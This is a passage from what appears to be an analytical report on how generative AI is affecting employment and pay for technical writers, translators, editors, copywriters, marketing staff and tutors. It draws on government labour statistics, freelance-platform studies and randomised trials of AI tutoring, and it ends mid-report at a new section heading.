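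Anthropic compared its scores with the previous set of projections and found that projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. By that estimate, an occupation with 75% exposure, the score for programmers, would be projected to grow 4.5 points less than one with no exposure. Theoretical exposure alone was not related to projected growth in this way.

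Anthropic treats this as some support for its measure, but the projections are not actual job losses, and they partly depend on exposure scores. BLS used the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and later the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to study for possible effects of AI. BLS was therefore less likely to adjust its projections for AI in occupations that the early ratings missed.

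## What has happened to technical writers, editors and translators

American employers had only slightly fewer technical writers in 2025 than in 2023, and the difference could be survey error. Freelancers did much worse. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, clients posted far fewer writing and translation jobs on the online platforms where many freelancers find work.

### Technical writers' jobs and pay

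The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates that the United States had 46,400 technical writers in 2025, with median pay of $90,390 a year, compared with $50,980 for all workers. It projects that their number will grow by 1%, or about 400 jobs, by 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5%. The agency expects new products to keep creating work for technical writers, but thinks AI tools may slow job growth by making each writer more productive.

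The table compares this with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' edition for 2023 and the 2024 figures in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

| Year | Technical writers | Projected growth over ten years | Expected openings a year | Median pay in May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 50,100 | 4% | 4,100 | $80,050 |
| 2024 | 56,400 | 1% | 4,500 | $91,670 |
| 2025 | 46,400 | 1% | 3,200 | $90,390 |

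These figures imply that the occupation grew by 13% in one year and shrank by 18% in the next, which is hard to believe. The projections draw on the Occupational Employment Statistics survey, and *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey* warns that the survey's published estimates are not designed for comparisons over time.

The survey's counts, which leave out the self-employed, changed less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had 47,970 technical writers in May 2023. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 45,500 for May 2025, a fall of 5%. The standard error of the 2023 figure is about 1,200 people. If the 2025 figure is equally uncertain, the fall is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it could well be due to chance.

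The survey is also slow to show changes in employment, because the 2025 estimate combines six rounds of answers collected between November 2022 and May 2025. If every employer had cut a tenth of its technical writers just before the last two rounds, the estimate would have fallen by only about 3%.

Median pay rose by 13% between May 2023 and May 2025. Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks became fewer and better paid after computers took over the easy part of their work. The same pattern would make sense here if models had taken over the easier drafting. But the median also rises when the worst-paid writers leave. The increase may also be unreliable, because all of it came in the first year, in the same data that produced the strange employment figures.

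Technical writing could shrink as an occupation without layoffs. Only about 40 of the 3,200 projected openings a year are new jobs, and the rest come from people retiring or changing occupation. If employers left half of those vacancies unfilled, the number of technical writers would fall by about 3.4% a year and be nearly 30% lower after ten years.

### The Snowflake layoffs

In March 2026 Snowflake, an American cloud data company, cut about 70 jobs. The technical documentation team was the main target, according to DigitalToday, which cites a Business Insider report of March 20. Snowflake confirmed the layoffs but did not disclose how many, according to LatestLY's *Snowflake Layoffs*. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Snowflake makes cuts as part of 'targeted adjustments' to the company's strategy*, the company described "targeted adjustments" to fit its long-term strategy and did not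 mention AI. Atlassian and Block, two other software companies that announced cuts around the same time, did give AI as a reason.

A more dramatic version of the story has since spread. TMCnet's *Snowflake Fired Every Technical Writer It Had* (2026) reports that Snowflake eliminated the whole department, and that the writers spent their final weeks helping to train the system that replaced them. According to the article, Snowflake's Project SnowWork can draft user guides and reference pages from source code in minutes.

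The training story comes from unnamed employees. It may be true, but the part about SnowWork doesn't match the company's description of the product. Two days before the Business Insider report, Snowflake (2026) announced SnowWork as a tool for business users, who can ask it for things like a slide deck of forecasts or a spreadsheet of customers likely to leave. Only a limited set of customers could try it then, and the announcement does not mention writing product documentation.

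Snowflake could still have used a different tool for its documentation. The State of AI reports that Snowflake's chief information officer built a pricing and billing platform with the company's own coding agent in five weekend sessions of about four hours each. Such an agent could presumably also draft a reference manual. But none of these reports shows who or what writes Snowflake's documentation now. The company may have decided to publish less, or its developers may have taken over the work, as people who expect technical skill to gain value would predict.

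The well-supported part of the story should still worry technical writers. According to TMCnet, Snowflake's product revenue had just grown by roughly 30%, so a shrinking business doesn't explain the cuts. A growing software company usually has more to document, but Snowflake still decided it needed fewer writers. TMCnet also mentions early reports that the documentation's quality had held up. A few months is too short to judge, because manuals become outdated gradually, as developers change the product and nobody corrects the pages.

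### Whether drafting was ever the expensive part

Many technical writers argue that a model that drafts pages does not replace them. In *Letter to a junior technical writer*, Ferri Benedetti (2026) tells a beginner that "writing was always the cheap part". He thinks good documentation depends on deciding how to organise the information and persuading people at the company to care about it. He says that even the best models cannot write good documentation without templates, style guides and plenty of context. He therefore sees the technical writer's job as designing the system that produces the pages.

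How much this protects writers depends on how they spend their time, and the letter gives no figures. If a model makes drafting ten times faster, the company saves 18% of the labour when drafting takes 20% of the working week, and 54% when it takes 60%. A company might put the smaller saving into better documentation, but with the larger one, most finance departments would be tempted to cut jobs.

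The comparison with architects is less reassuring than Ferri Benedetti intends, because a building needs far fewer architects than bricklayers. One writer who sets up the templates, chooses what the model reads and reviews the results might do the work of a team. That writer would have a more interesting and probably better-paid job, but the rest of the team would have to find other work.

Ferri Benedetti thinks the quiet job of typing release notes disappeared two years ago, and warns that beginners may never see a junior opening at a technology company. He advises them to find work through contacts and publish their own projects, since a degree will not be enough. He also expects them to learn on the job from more experienced people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes similar training at large companies, where new technical writers may shadow experienced ones before taking on projects.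 A company that has dismissed most of its documentation team can hardly offer such training.

### Documentation for AI agents

Some people in the business argue that documentation is becoming more valuable because AI agents now read it. For example, a developer who wants to add payments to a website may ask a coding assistant to do it, and the assistant looks up the payment company's documentation. According to TMCnet, Mintlify, which hosts documentation sites, has reported that AI agents account for close to half of those sites' traffic.

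*What happens to documentation when AI is the interface?* (ellis, 2026) argues that customers may stop using a program's menus and instead ask an assistant to operate it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. Documentation would then become part of how the program operates, because the assistant would rely on it to work out what the program can do. In the article's example, a financial application has a function called `transfer_funds`, and a basic reference page might state that the source account is a string, meaning a piece of text.

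That is enough to call the function but not to use it safely. An agent also needs to know whether a transfer can be reversed, and whether trying again after a lost connection could send the money twice. If the manual leaves this out, a person might phone the company, but an agent might guess. A model often cannot find these facts in the code, so a technical writer who gets them from the engineers could prevent expensive mistakes.

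The sources of these claims have commercial interests. Mintlify sells documentation software, TMCnet's article steers readers towards such platforms, and ellis writes for Cherryleaf, a British company that sells documentation services, including audits of whether content is ready for AI. The traffic figure also overstates how much agents matter to sales if an agent opens ten pages to answer a question that a person would answer by opening one. ellis expects access through AI to be an extra option, because software companies will not want to give up control of their own interfaces.

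The argument is also better evidence that documentation is valuable than that companies will need many writers. A company could consider its documentation essential and still have a model write nearly all of it, with one person supplying the facts that aren't in the code. Dull prose is no obstacle to agents, so the company would have even less reason to pay for polished writing. Documentation for agents protects writers' jobs only if companies find that the facts missing from the code are numerous, change often and take a lot of work to collect.

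### Freelancers after ChatGPT

On a freelance platform such as Upwork, a client posts a job and freelancers offer to do it. The platforms record every posting and payment, so economists could look for effects of ChatGPT within months of its release.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare Upwork freelancers who offered services that ChatGPT could also provide, such as proofreading and copy-editing, with freelancers in less affected services. Relative to the others, the exposed freelancers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, which implies that they earned about 3% less per job.

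A good record did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best lost more than the rest. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests why. In their experiment, 453 college-educated professionals did short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails, and a random half could use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers improved most, which narrowed the gap in quality. A client who gets decent prose from a cheap freelancer with ChatGPT has less reason to pay extra for an excellent one.

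The experiment is now dated, because it used a model from early 2023. Its tasks took 20 to 30 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular company. It also measured how fast people write, which does not determine how many writers clients will pay.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) examined job postings on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to postings for jobs that need more manual work. Postings for writing fell by about 30% and those for software and web development by about 21%. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more, which suggests that clients had stopped paying for the simplest work.

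A 21% fall in postings and a 2% fall in jobs per freelancer can both be true because the two studies count different things. Many postings never lead to a contract. If some freelancers also give up, those who remain can get nearly as many jobs as before even though far fewer are posted.

In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) tried to separate work that a model replaces from work it complements. They used software to sort job postings into 116 groups by the skills required, then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT could replace each skill, complement it or do neither. Demand for replaceable skills, including writing and translation, fell by between 20% and 50% compared with the earlier trend. The sharpest falls were in jobs lasting one to three weeks.

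Demand grew for some of the work that ChatGPT complemented. Postings for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, and those for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. But clients generally wanted fewer beginners, even in the complementary groups. This fits Ferri Benedetti's warning to junior technical writers, although starting a career on a freelance platform is very different from starting one in a documentation department.

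Estimates of these falls depend on assumptions about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Demand for online freelancers was unusual during the pandemic, so a trend that starts in those years may be a poor guide to later demand. The comparison between kinds of work is more reliable than any single percentage, because the end of the pandemic affected programmers and writers alike. All three platform studies also cover only ChatGPT's early days, so they show which work clients stopped buying first but not how much clients would still buy now that models are much better.

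Freelancers feel such changes sooner than employees because clients buy their work by the piece. Suppose a company orders ten articles a month from a freelancer, then starts producing four of them with a model. The freelancer's income from that client falls by 40% the next month, and the company doesn't have to dismiss anyone or give a reason.

An employee whose work shrinks by 40% still gets a full salary. The employer may find them other tasks or wait for someone in the department to leave. BLS expects about 7% of technical writers to leave the occupation each year. At that rate, a company that needs a fifth fewer writers could wait about three years and lay off nobody. Employment figures could therefore show no sharp drop for a long time after the work has begun to disappear.

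However, employees will not necessarily suffer the same losses later. Clients send freelancers the work that is easiest to hand over, such as a 500-word article with a clear brief, and this is also the easiest work to give to a model. A staff technical writer who attends planning meetings and tests each release does much that no client would post on a freelance platform. Self-employment also seems to be rare among technical writers, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 900 fewer employees than its total for the occupation. Platform data may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen to technical writers.

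### Translators

Translators have worked with machine drafts for longer than other writers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* describes two kinds of program they use. One stores sentences that people have already translated and offers them again when a similar sentence turns up. The other translates new text, and the translator then corrects the result, which is called post-editing. Technical writers who review pages drafted by a language model are starting to work in much the same way.

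In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimated how machine translation had affected jobs by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States with differing uptake of Google Translate. For each additional percentage point of use, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They calculate that, without machine translation, the country would have gained more than 28,000 additional translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

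The occupation had 78,300 jobs in 2023, so it would otherwise have been over a third bigger. But these jobs were never created, so they do not show up as layoffs or, necessarily, as a fall in employment. Most of the period studied was also before ChatGPT, so the study is mainly about an older and weaker technology.

Comparing local areas is not well suited to this occupation because translators usually receive and send their work electronically. A company in Boston that switches to Google Translate may take work from a translator in Texas. The local comparison would miss that loss, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate. But places that adopted Google Translate quickly may also have differed in other ways that affected translators.

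More recent official figures are consistent with the view that freelancers lose work first. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, of whom 32% were self-employed. By 2025, BLS put the total at 73,900 and the self-employed share at 28%. The other rows of the table are calculated from these numbers.

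| Interpreters and translators | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 78,300 | 73,900 | −6% |
| Self-employed | About 25,100 | About 20,700 | −17% |
| Employees | About 53,200 | About 53,200 | None |

On these figures, all of the jobs lost were freelance ones. Because the percentages are rounded, self-employment could have fallen by anywhere from 14% to 20%, but the conclusion is the same across that range. A stronger reason for caution is that the figures come from the same series of projections that gave implausible figures for technical writers in 2024. The total for translators did at least fall steadily, since O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives a national figure of 75,300 for 2024.

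Median pay for those who kept jobs as employees rose only 1.2%, from $59,440 in May 2024 to $60,170 a year later, while the median for all workers rose by 3%.

BLS projects that employment of interpreters and translators will grow 2% by 2035. It expects a diverse population, globalisation and the needs of the military and national security agencies to create work. It also expects video calls to increase demand for sign language interpreters. Because BLS counts the two occupations together, growth in interpreting, which involves speech or sign language, could hide a decline in translation.

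The Bureau of Labor Statistics argues that computers cannot fully automate many translation jobs because in most cases they cannot yet match a human translator. Even if that is still true, it gives translators limited protection, because some clients don't need that quality. A hotel that wants its breakfast menu in six languages needs a translation that guests can understand, and will not pay much for a better one. The quality of a human translation matters more for a contract or a patient's consent form.

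### Editors and proofreaders

Editing is a larger occupation than technical writing or translation, with about 105,000 jobs in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Editors* projects that employment will fall 1% by 2035 and attributes this to the decline of printed newspapers and magazines. Its outlook for editors does not mention AI, although the agency's general release, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that generative AI will limit demand for some jobs in arts and media.

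The decline of print makes it hard to identify any effect of AI on editors. Newspaper publishers employ 12% of them, and newspapers were losing readers long before ChatGPT. A newspaper that cuts its copy desk in 2026 may do so because it is short of money, because it has a model that corrects grammar, or both. Editors' median pay rose by 3.5% in the year to May 2025, slightly more than median pay for all workers did, so there is no sign of a collapse in what employers will pay for editing.

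More machine-written text could create work for editors, since somebody has to decide whether it is true and worth publishing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists checking facts and judging submissions among editors' duties. It also lists correcting spelling and grammar, which models already do well.

Proofreaders do little else, so they should be in more danger than editors. OpenAI places them among the occupations at higher risk of automation. Yet Wagedex reports that the official projection for proofreaders is also a fall of 1%, in their case from 2024 to 2034. The figures may match more because the agency is cautious about new technology than because the two jobs are likely to fare equally well.

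## What has happened to marketing and copywriting

Copywriters seem to have lost work since ChatGPT appeared, but marketing jobs in the United States grew faster than jobs in general between 2023 and 2025. Both can be true because writing is only one part of marketing.

### The tasks in a marketing job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Market Research Analysts* describes people who forecast sales, design surveys, study competitors' prices, measure whether a campaign worked and present the results to clients. The official category also covers marketing specialists. O*NET OnLine's *Market Research Analysts and Marketing Specialists* lists "content strategist" as a job title and mentions helping a company appear higher in search results. Copywriters write the advertisements, emails and web pages, while other people buy the advertising space and choose the strategy.

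A language model can write routine copy without help, in as many variants as a company wants. It mostly assists people with analysis, strategy and client work. Advertising platforms already use other kinds of software to bid for ad space.

| Task | What software can do alone | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing copy | Write routine product descriptions, emails and posts | Supply facts the model lacks and approve claims that could get the company sued |
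| Producing variants | Rewrite one advertisement for dozens of audiences | Decide which differences are worth testing |
| Analysing markets | Summarise reviews, run statistical tests and draft a report | Design the study and notice when the data describe the wrong customers |
| Buying advertising | Bid for space and choose who sees each advertisement | Set the budget and the goal |
| Choosing a strategy | Suggest and compare options | Pick one and answer for the result |
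| Dealing with clients | Prepare slides and draft replies | Find out what the client wants, and negotiate |

### An experiment with 11,024 advertisements

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 Americans make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 people to work with an AI agent and 976 to work with another person. Each team had 40 minutes to submit as many advertisements as it could, with a chance of a $100 prize that depended on quality as well as quantity. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only a person could submit the finished advertisement.

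People who worked with the agent each produced 50% more advertisements than people who worked with another person, but a person and an agent together made fewer than two people did. If two people make eight advertisements, one person with an agent makes six, which is a quarter less output from half the labour.

The experiment had nobody working alone, so it cannot show how much the agent added. Two strangers who have to agree on a headline may well be slower than one person deciding alone, and the human pairs spent more of their messages on small talk and reassurance.

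A separate group of 1,168 Americans rated the advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7. Text from the human–AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from the human pairs, but the human–AI teams' pictures scored 0.14 points lower. The raters said they were about equally likely to click on advertisements from either type of team.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in early 2025. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in click rate, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. Advertisements with better text did get more clicks, about 3.5% more for each extra point on the scale. From this, Ju and Aral estimate that the agent's better writing raised the click rate by about 1%, a gain too small to show up in the overall comparison.

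An advertiser would hardly notice a gain of that size either. At the experiment's average click rate of 0.14%, confirming a 1% improvement by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 90 million views of each version. At the average price of $7.53 a click, each version would cost nearly $1 million to test. A company that compares a competent copywriter with a model will therefore usually see no reliable difference in clicks and may well choose the cheaper one.

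The participants were members of the public, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would compare with a professional copywriter. The experiment is more relevant to a small business whose owner writes its advertisements. Ju and Aral revised their paper in October 2026, but the results come from a 2024 model. They expect AI to get better at choosing and designing images, which was the agent's weakness.

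### Marketing jobs since ChatGPT

Economists at Goldman Sachs have found that AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports this finding but gives no figure for marketing alone. The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That total covers every industry and leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling without announcing layoffs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman's view from August that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

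Advertising and public relations companies were shrinking before that. They had 488,600 jobs in May 2025, 9.9% fewer than a year earlier, according to Digiday's *How employment is projected to transform in media during the AI era* (2025). AI may explain some of the loss, but agencies also cut jobs when clients spend less or bring the work in-house.

The figures for marketing occupations look much better. Kaplan Collection Agency's *Are Marketing Jobs Growing Faster Than the Rest of the U.S. Labor*, a company blog post that adds up official data, found that core marketing jobs grew by 5.7% between May 2023 and May 2025, while all jobs grew by about 2.4%. The data come from the same slow survey that covers technical writers, so a recent fall would barely show.

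The two sets of figures can both be right because one counts jobs by industry and the other by occupation. Market research analysts and marketing specialists held 941,700 jobs in 2024, and no single industry accounted for more than about a tenth of those jobs. If a bank drops its advertising agency and hires two marketing specialists to run campaigns with AI, the advertising industry shrinks while the number of marketing specialists grows.

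Official projections show more jobs for people who study customers and fewer for people who manage advertising. WageDex's *Marketing Managers*, which republishes government figures, shows employment of market research analysts and marketing specialists growing by 7.0% from 2025 to 2035, twice the rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for all jobs, while the number of advertising and promotions managers falls by 3.7%. This only partly fits the prediction that copywriters will lose while people who plan campaigns and measure results gain, because advertising managers do a lot of planning. They are also well paid, with median pay of $159,660 in May 2024 for advertising, promotions and marketing managers together, about twice the $76,950 that analysts earned.

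The agency's reasons for expecting more analysts are less convincing than they were a few years ago. In its previous projections, it argued that companies would need people to analyse huge collections of social media comments and product reviews. But language models are good at reading and sorting such text. A company may still want an analyst to decide what to do about complaints, but it may not need to hire more analysts to read them.

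As with technical writers, employers could reduce their marketing staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Only about 6,300 of the 87,200 yearly openings for analysts in those earlier projections were new jobs. A single bad year would still be weak evidence that AI was causing a decline. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series based on a government household survey, shows that full-time employment in the occupation fell by 7% in 2015, long before ChatGPT.

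### What copywriters report

Copywriters are harder to track because official statistics count them with novelists and other authors. The best evidence is indirect: postings for all kinds of writing fell on freelance platforms after ChatGPT's release. *Weekly Drop Media Newsletter* (2026), from the media careers site Mediabistro, suggests that hiring may be down in copywriting, content and brand marketing, but this is more an impression than a measurement.

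The journalist Brian Merchant has collected copywriters' accounts for the series "AI Killed My Job". In the instalment, which Willison (2025) links to in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, 12 professionals describe how AI copywriting tools devastated their careers. One had felt valued and hoped to provide jobs for others, but ended up "relegated to someone who edits AI" output.

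These stories show how copywriting work can disappear, and that some of what replaces it is worse. They do not measure how common this is, because a copywriter whose clients came back after failing to fix a model's draft would have had little reason to contribute to a series with that title.

### The demand for storytellers

People who doubt that AI threatens marketing writers often point out that companies are hiring "storytellers". *Why Company Storytellers Are Growing in Popularity* (2026), from the American public relations trade association PRSA, reports that the share of LinkedIn job postings containing the word "storyteller" doubled in the year to November 26, 2025. There were about 70,000 such listings, more than 50,000 of them in marketing, according to YPulse's *Corporate America’s new hottest job title is also one of the oldest* (2025).

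The number of jobs for storytellers may be far smaller than this total. Mediabistro notes that the count includes advertisements that list "storyteller" among the required skills, as well as those that use it as a job title. An advertisement for a marketing manager who is "a natural storyteller" is therefore counted, even though marketing manager is not a new kind of job.

Patti, in *But Will They Let The Storytellers Cook*, thinks some of these storytelling jobs are retitled positions in social media, public relations and marketing. The software company Notion created its storytelling team of ten by merging its communications, social media and influencer departments. The large insurer USAA did hire four storytellers in under a year, according to YPulse, but four jobs would not absorb many unemployed copywriters.

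The best-known openings are also too senior for most of them, and a freelancer who used to write product descriptions is unlikely to get one. Microsoft was looking for a senior director of "narrative and storytelling" who would be part cybersecurity technologist, part communicator and part marketer. Vanta, which makes software for complying with security rules, offered its head of storytelling up to $274,000 a year.

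All this coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. *Now hiring human storytellers*, a blog post by the content marketing agency Brafton, notes that nearly every article on the trend cites one Wall Street Journal report, which used LinkedIn's data. LinkedIn earns money from job advertisements, though it is also well placed to count them.

AI may not be the main reason for the trend. PRSA links it to the decline of journalism, because a company that can no longer get reporters to write about it may hire someone to tell its story directly. Still, AI companies seem to see some value in people who can do this. PRNEWS's *LinkedIn Data Reveals the 5 Skills Redefining Communications in the AI Age* names Anthropic, whose own model can write press releases, among the companies hiring for such roles.

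Jobs editing AI drafts are harder to count because employers may still advertise them as copywriter or content manager jobs. The copywriter in Merchant's collection found such work but considered it a demotion.

### Why distinctive copy could gain while copywriters lose

Cheap average copy could make unusual copy more valuable. Ju and Aral found that the human–AI teams wrote more similar text than the human pairs did, and that people who left more of the writing to the agent got better-rated but more typical results. If every shoe company used such an agent, their advertisements would start to sound the same, and an unusual one might stand out.

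The experiment on X could not test what happens when similar copy fills a whole market. Every advertisement was for the same report, and the researchers divided them by location so that people in any one area could see at most five.

Variety also matters because advertisers can test several versions and keep the best. Suppose a model writes ten advertisements that each get clicks from 0.14% of viewers. A copywriter also writes ten, of which nine get 0.1% and one gets 0.5%. Both sets average 0.14%, but an advertiser who finds the copywriter's best one and spends the remaining budget on it gets more than three times as many clicks from that budget. A few thousand views of each version would probably be enough to find it, compared with the 90 million needed to confirm a 1% improvement. It therefore takes far less testing to show that a copywriter occasionally writes something exceptional than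 to show that one is always slightly better than the model.

Some evidence goes against this hopeful view. Good records did not protect freelancers on Upwork from ChatGPT. A good record is not the same as an unusual style, but clients apparently did not start paying more for the best people. The sameness of AI copy may also be avoidable. Ju and Aral found no loss of variety among human–AI teams that kept their messages to the task, though better teams may simply have communicated that way. If clear instructions are enough to prevent sameness, a marketer who writes poorly could also get distinctive copy from a model.

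Even if distinctive writers gain, there may be far fewer copywriters overall. Suppose an industry employs 90 people who write average copy for $60,000 a year and ten who write distinctive copy for $100,000. If models do 70% of the average work, 27 of those jobs remain. Companies spend some of the savings on distinctive copy, so those jobs increase to 15 and their pay to $130,000, but the industry now employs 42 copywriters instead of 100.

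The industry now has 42 copywriters instead of 100, but their average pay has risen by a third, from $64,000 to $85,000. Job postings for distinctive writers have grown by half, so a report that companies are competing for storytellers could be true even though there are fewer jobs overall. To keep all 100 people employed, the industry would have needed 73 distinctive writers instead of 15. Companies might want that many if good copy greatly increased their sales, but they are more likely to use cheap copy for most purposes and pay for better writing when they launch a product.

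## What has happened to teaching and tutoring

The United States will probably employ slightly fewer high school teachers in 2034 than in 2024, mainly because it will have fewer children. Language models threaten these teachers less than they threaten people who sell explanations or exercises without running a class, such as some private tutors and online course writers.

### Why teachers' exposure scores disagree

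Teachers rank high on measures of exposure to language models that are based on language ability, and lower on those that also count running a class. On the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, university teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law make up four of the five most exposed occupations.

The mix of text work and other work varies a lot among people who teach:

| Group | What a model can do | What still needs a person |
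| --- | --- | --- |
| Schoolteachers | Plan lessons, write worksheets, mark homework | Run the class, motivate pupils, keep them safe |
| University teachers | Draft lectures, answer routine questions, mark problem sets | Supervise research, examine students in person |
| Private tutors | Explain, set practice problems, correct mistakes | Keep a reluctant pupil working |
| Course makers | Write exercises, explanations and quizzes | Decide what to teach and find out whether people learn it |

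### Three trials of AI tutors

Three large randomised trials published in 2026 had very different results, but none tested an AI tutor in place of a teacher. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' results vary. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th to the 54th percentile, and is about the median effect in trials of school programmes.

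| Place | Participants | What the teacher did | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Designed and led every lesson | +0.26 SD in mathematics after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | Led remedial sessions in which pupils could consult the tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in mathematics over a school year |
| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors | Taught the course and added a chatbot to its website | −0.37 SD in final grades, among sections of the same course |

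Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini, Google's model, in half of their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave solutions. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

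Google equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, but that figure is high partly because pupils in poorer countries tend to learn little in a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The results imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 SD for one who started one standard deviation below.

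Some of the gain may have come from the pair work and discussion, since the other classes kept their usual lessons. Google considers the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's. The trial gives no evidence that using a model instead of a qualified teacher would work, though Sierra Leone's government might be tempted to try it because the country is short of qualified teachers.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, in Tennessee schools. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups in each school to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. An adult led each session, which lasted 25 to 40 minutes and had about four to eight pupils.

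The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but in the second year the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student but that most students do not use it that way.

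Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers to emphasise the estimate of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. Khan founded the organisation, but the figure comes from the study. Even this estimate is only about half the average effect of human tutoring, which is roughly 0.3 SD.

Software that tutors less well than people can still take work from them if it is cheap enough. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises results by 0.3 SD, the software achieves almost a quarter of the gain for 0.5% of the price. The $15 probably excludes pay for the adult who led the session, whom the district was already paying, but a district that cannot afford tutors may well settle for the software.

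The Maryland result is weak evidence about AI tutoring. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of the instructors a chatbot that could draw on their course materials. Students of the instructors who had the chatbot got lower grades and took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the reduction in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

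However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access to the chatbot ever opened it, and that about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole fall of 0.37 SD came from these users, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Chance differences between the instructors seem a more likely explanation, since only two of them ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students towards answers instead of giving them.

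Students who used the chatbot were more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. If the chatbot caused this, it replaced a small part of the instructors' work. But students who prefer not to ask people may be more likely to use chatbots.

Instructors had more control in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), where they built their own AI tools to deal with problems in their classes. Learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations measured by class and 0.32 measured by student. The classes were mostly in applied science, technology and engineering. Building and improving such a tool adds to the instructor's work, at least at first.

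### Keen students and reluctant ones

AI has matched human tutors when students are willing to study. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools use for admission. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, although the AI tutors ran on fairly simple instructions. This is the most direct evidence that a model can replace a tutor.

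Other experiments also find gains, though usually smaller than those from human tutoring. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 earlier studies. In its own experiment, access to AI increased what students learned in a single session by about a quarter, but the advantage faded afterwards.

Schoolchildren often need someone to make them start working. LA School Report describes a study in which pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutoring program, but used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. An official in a district that is trying to limit screen time said that extra help "has to come from a human teacher".

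Teachers may be able to get pupils to use the software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a mathematics program in which teachers choose the problems and pupils can talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. About half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week, which is a lot for educational software. These pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

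Tutoring companies can also have a person supervise the AI. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which a model wrote replies to students in an online chat and a human tutor reviewed them. Oreopoulos and Low report that these students did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. A tutor who only has to approve replies can presumably handle more students at once, so the company would need fewer tutors unless it found more customers.

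### What happens to the time teachers save

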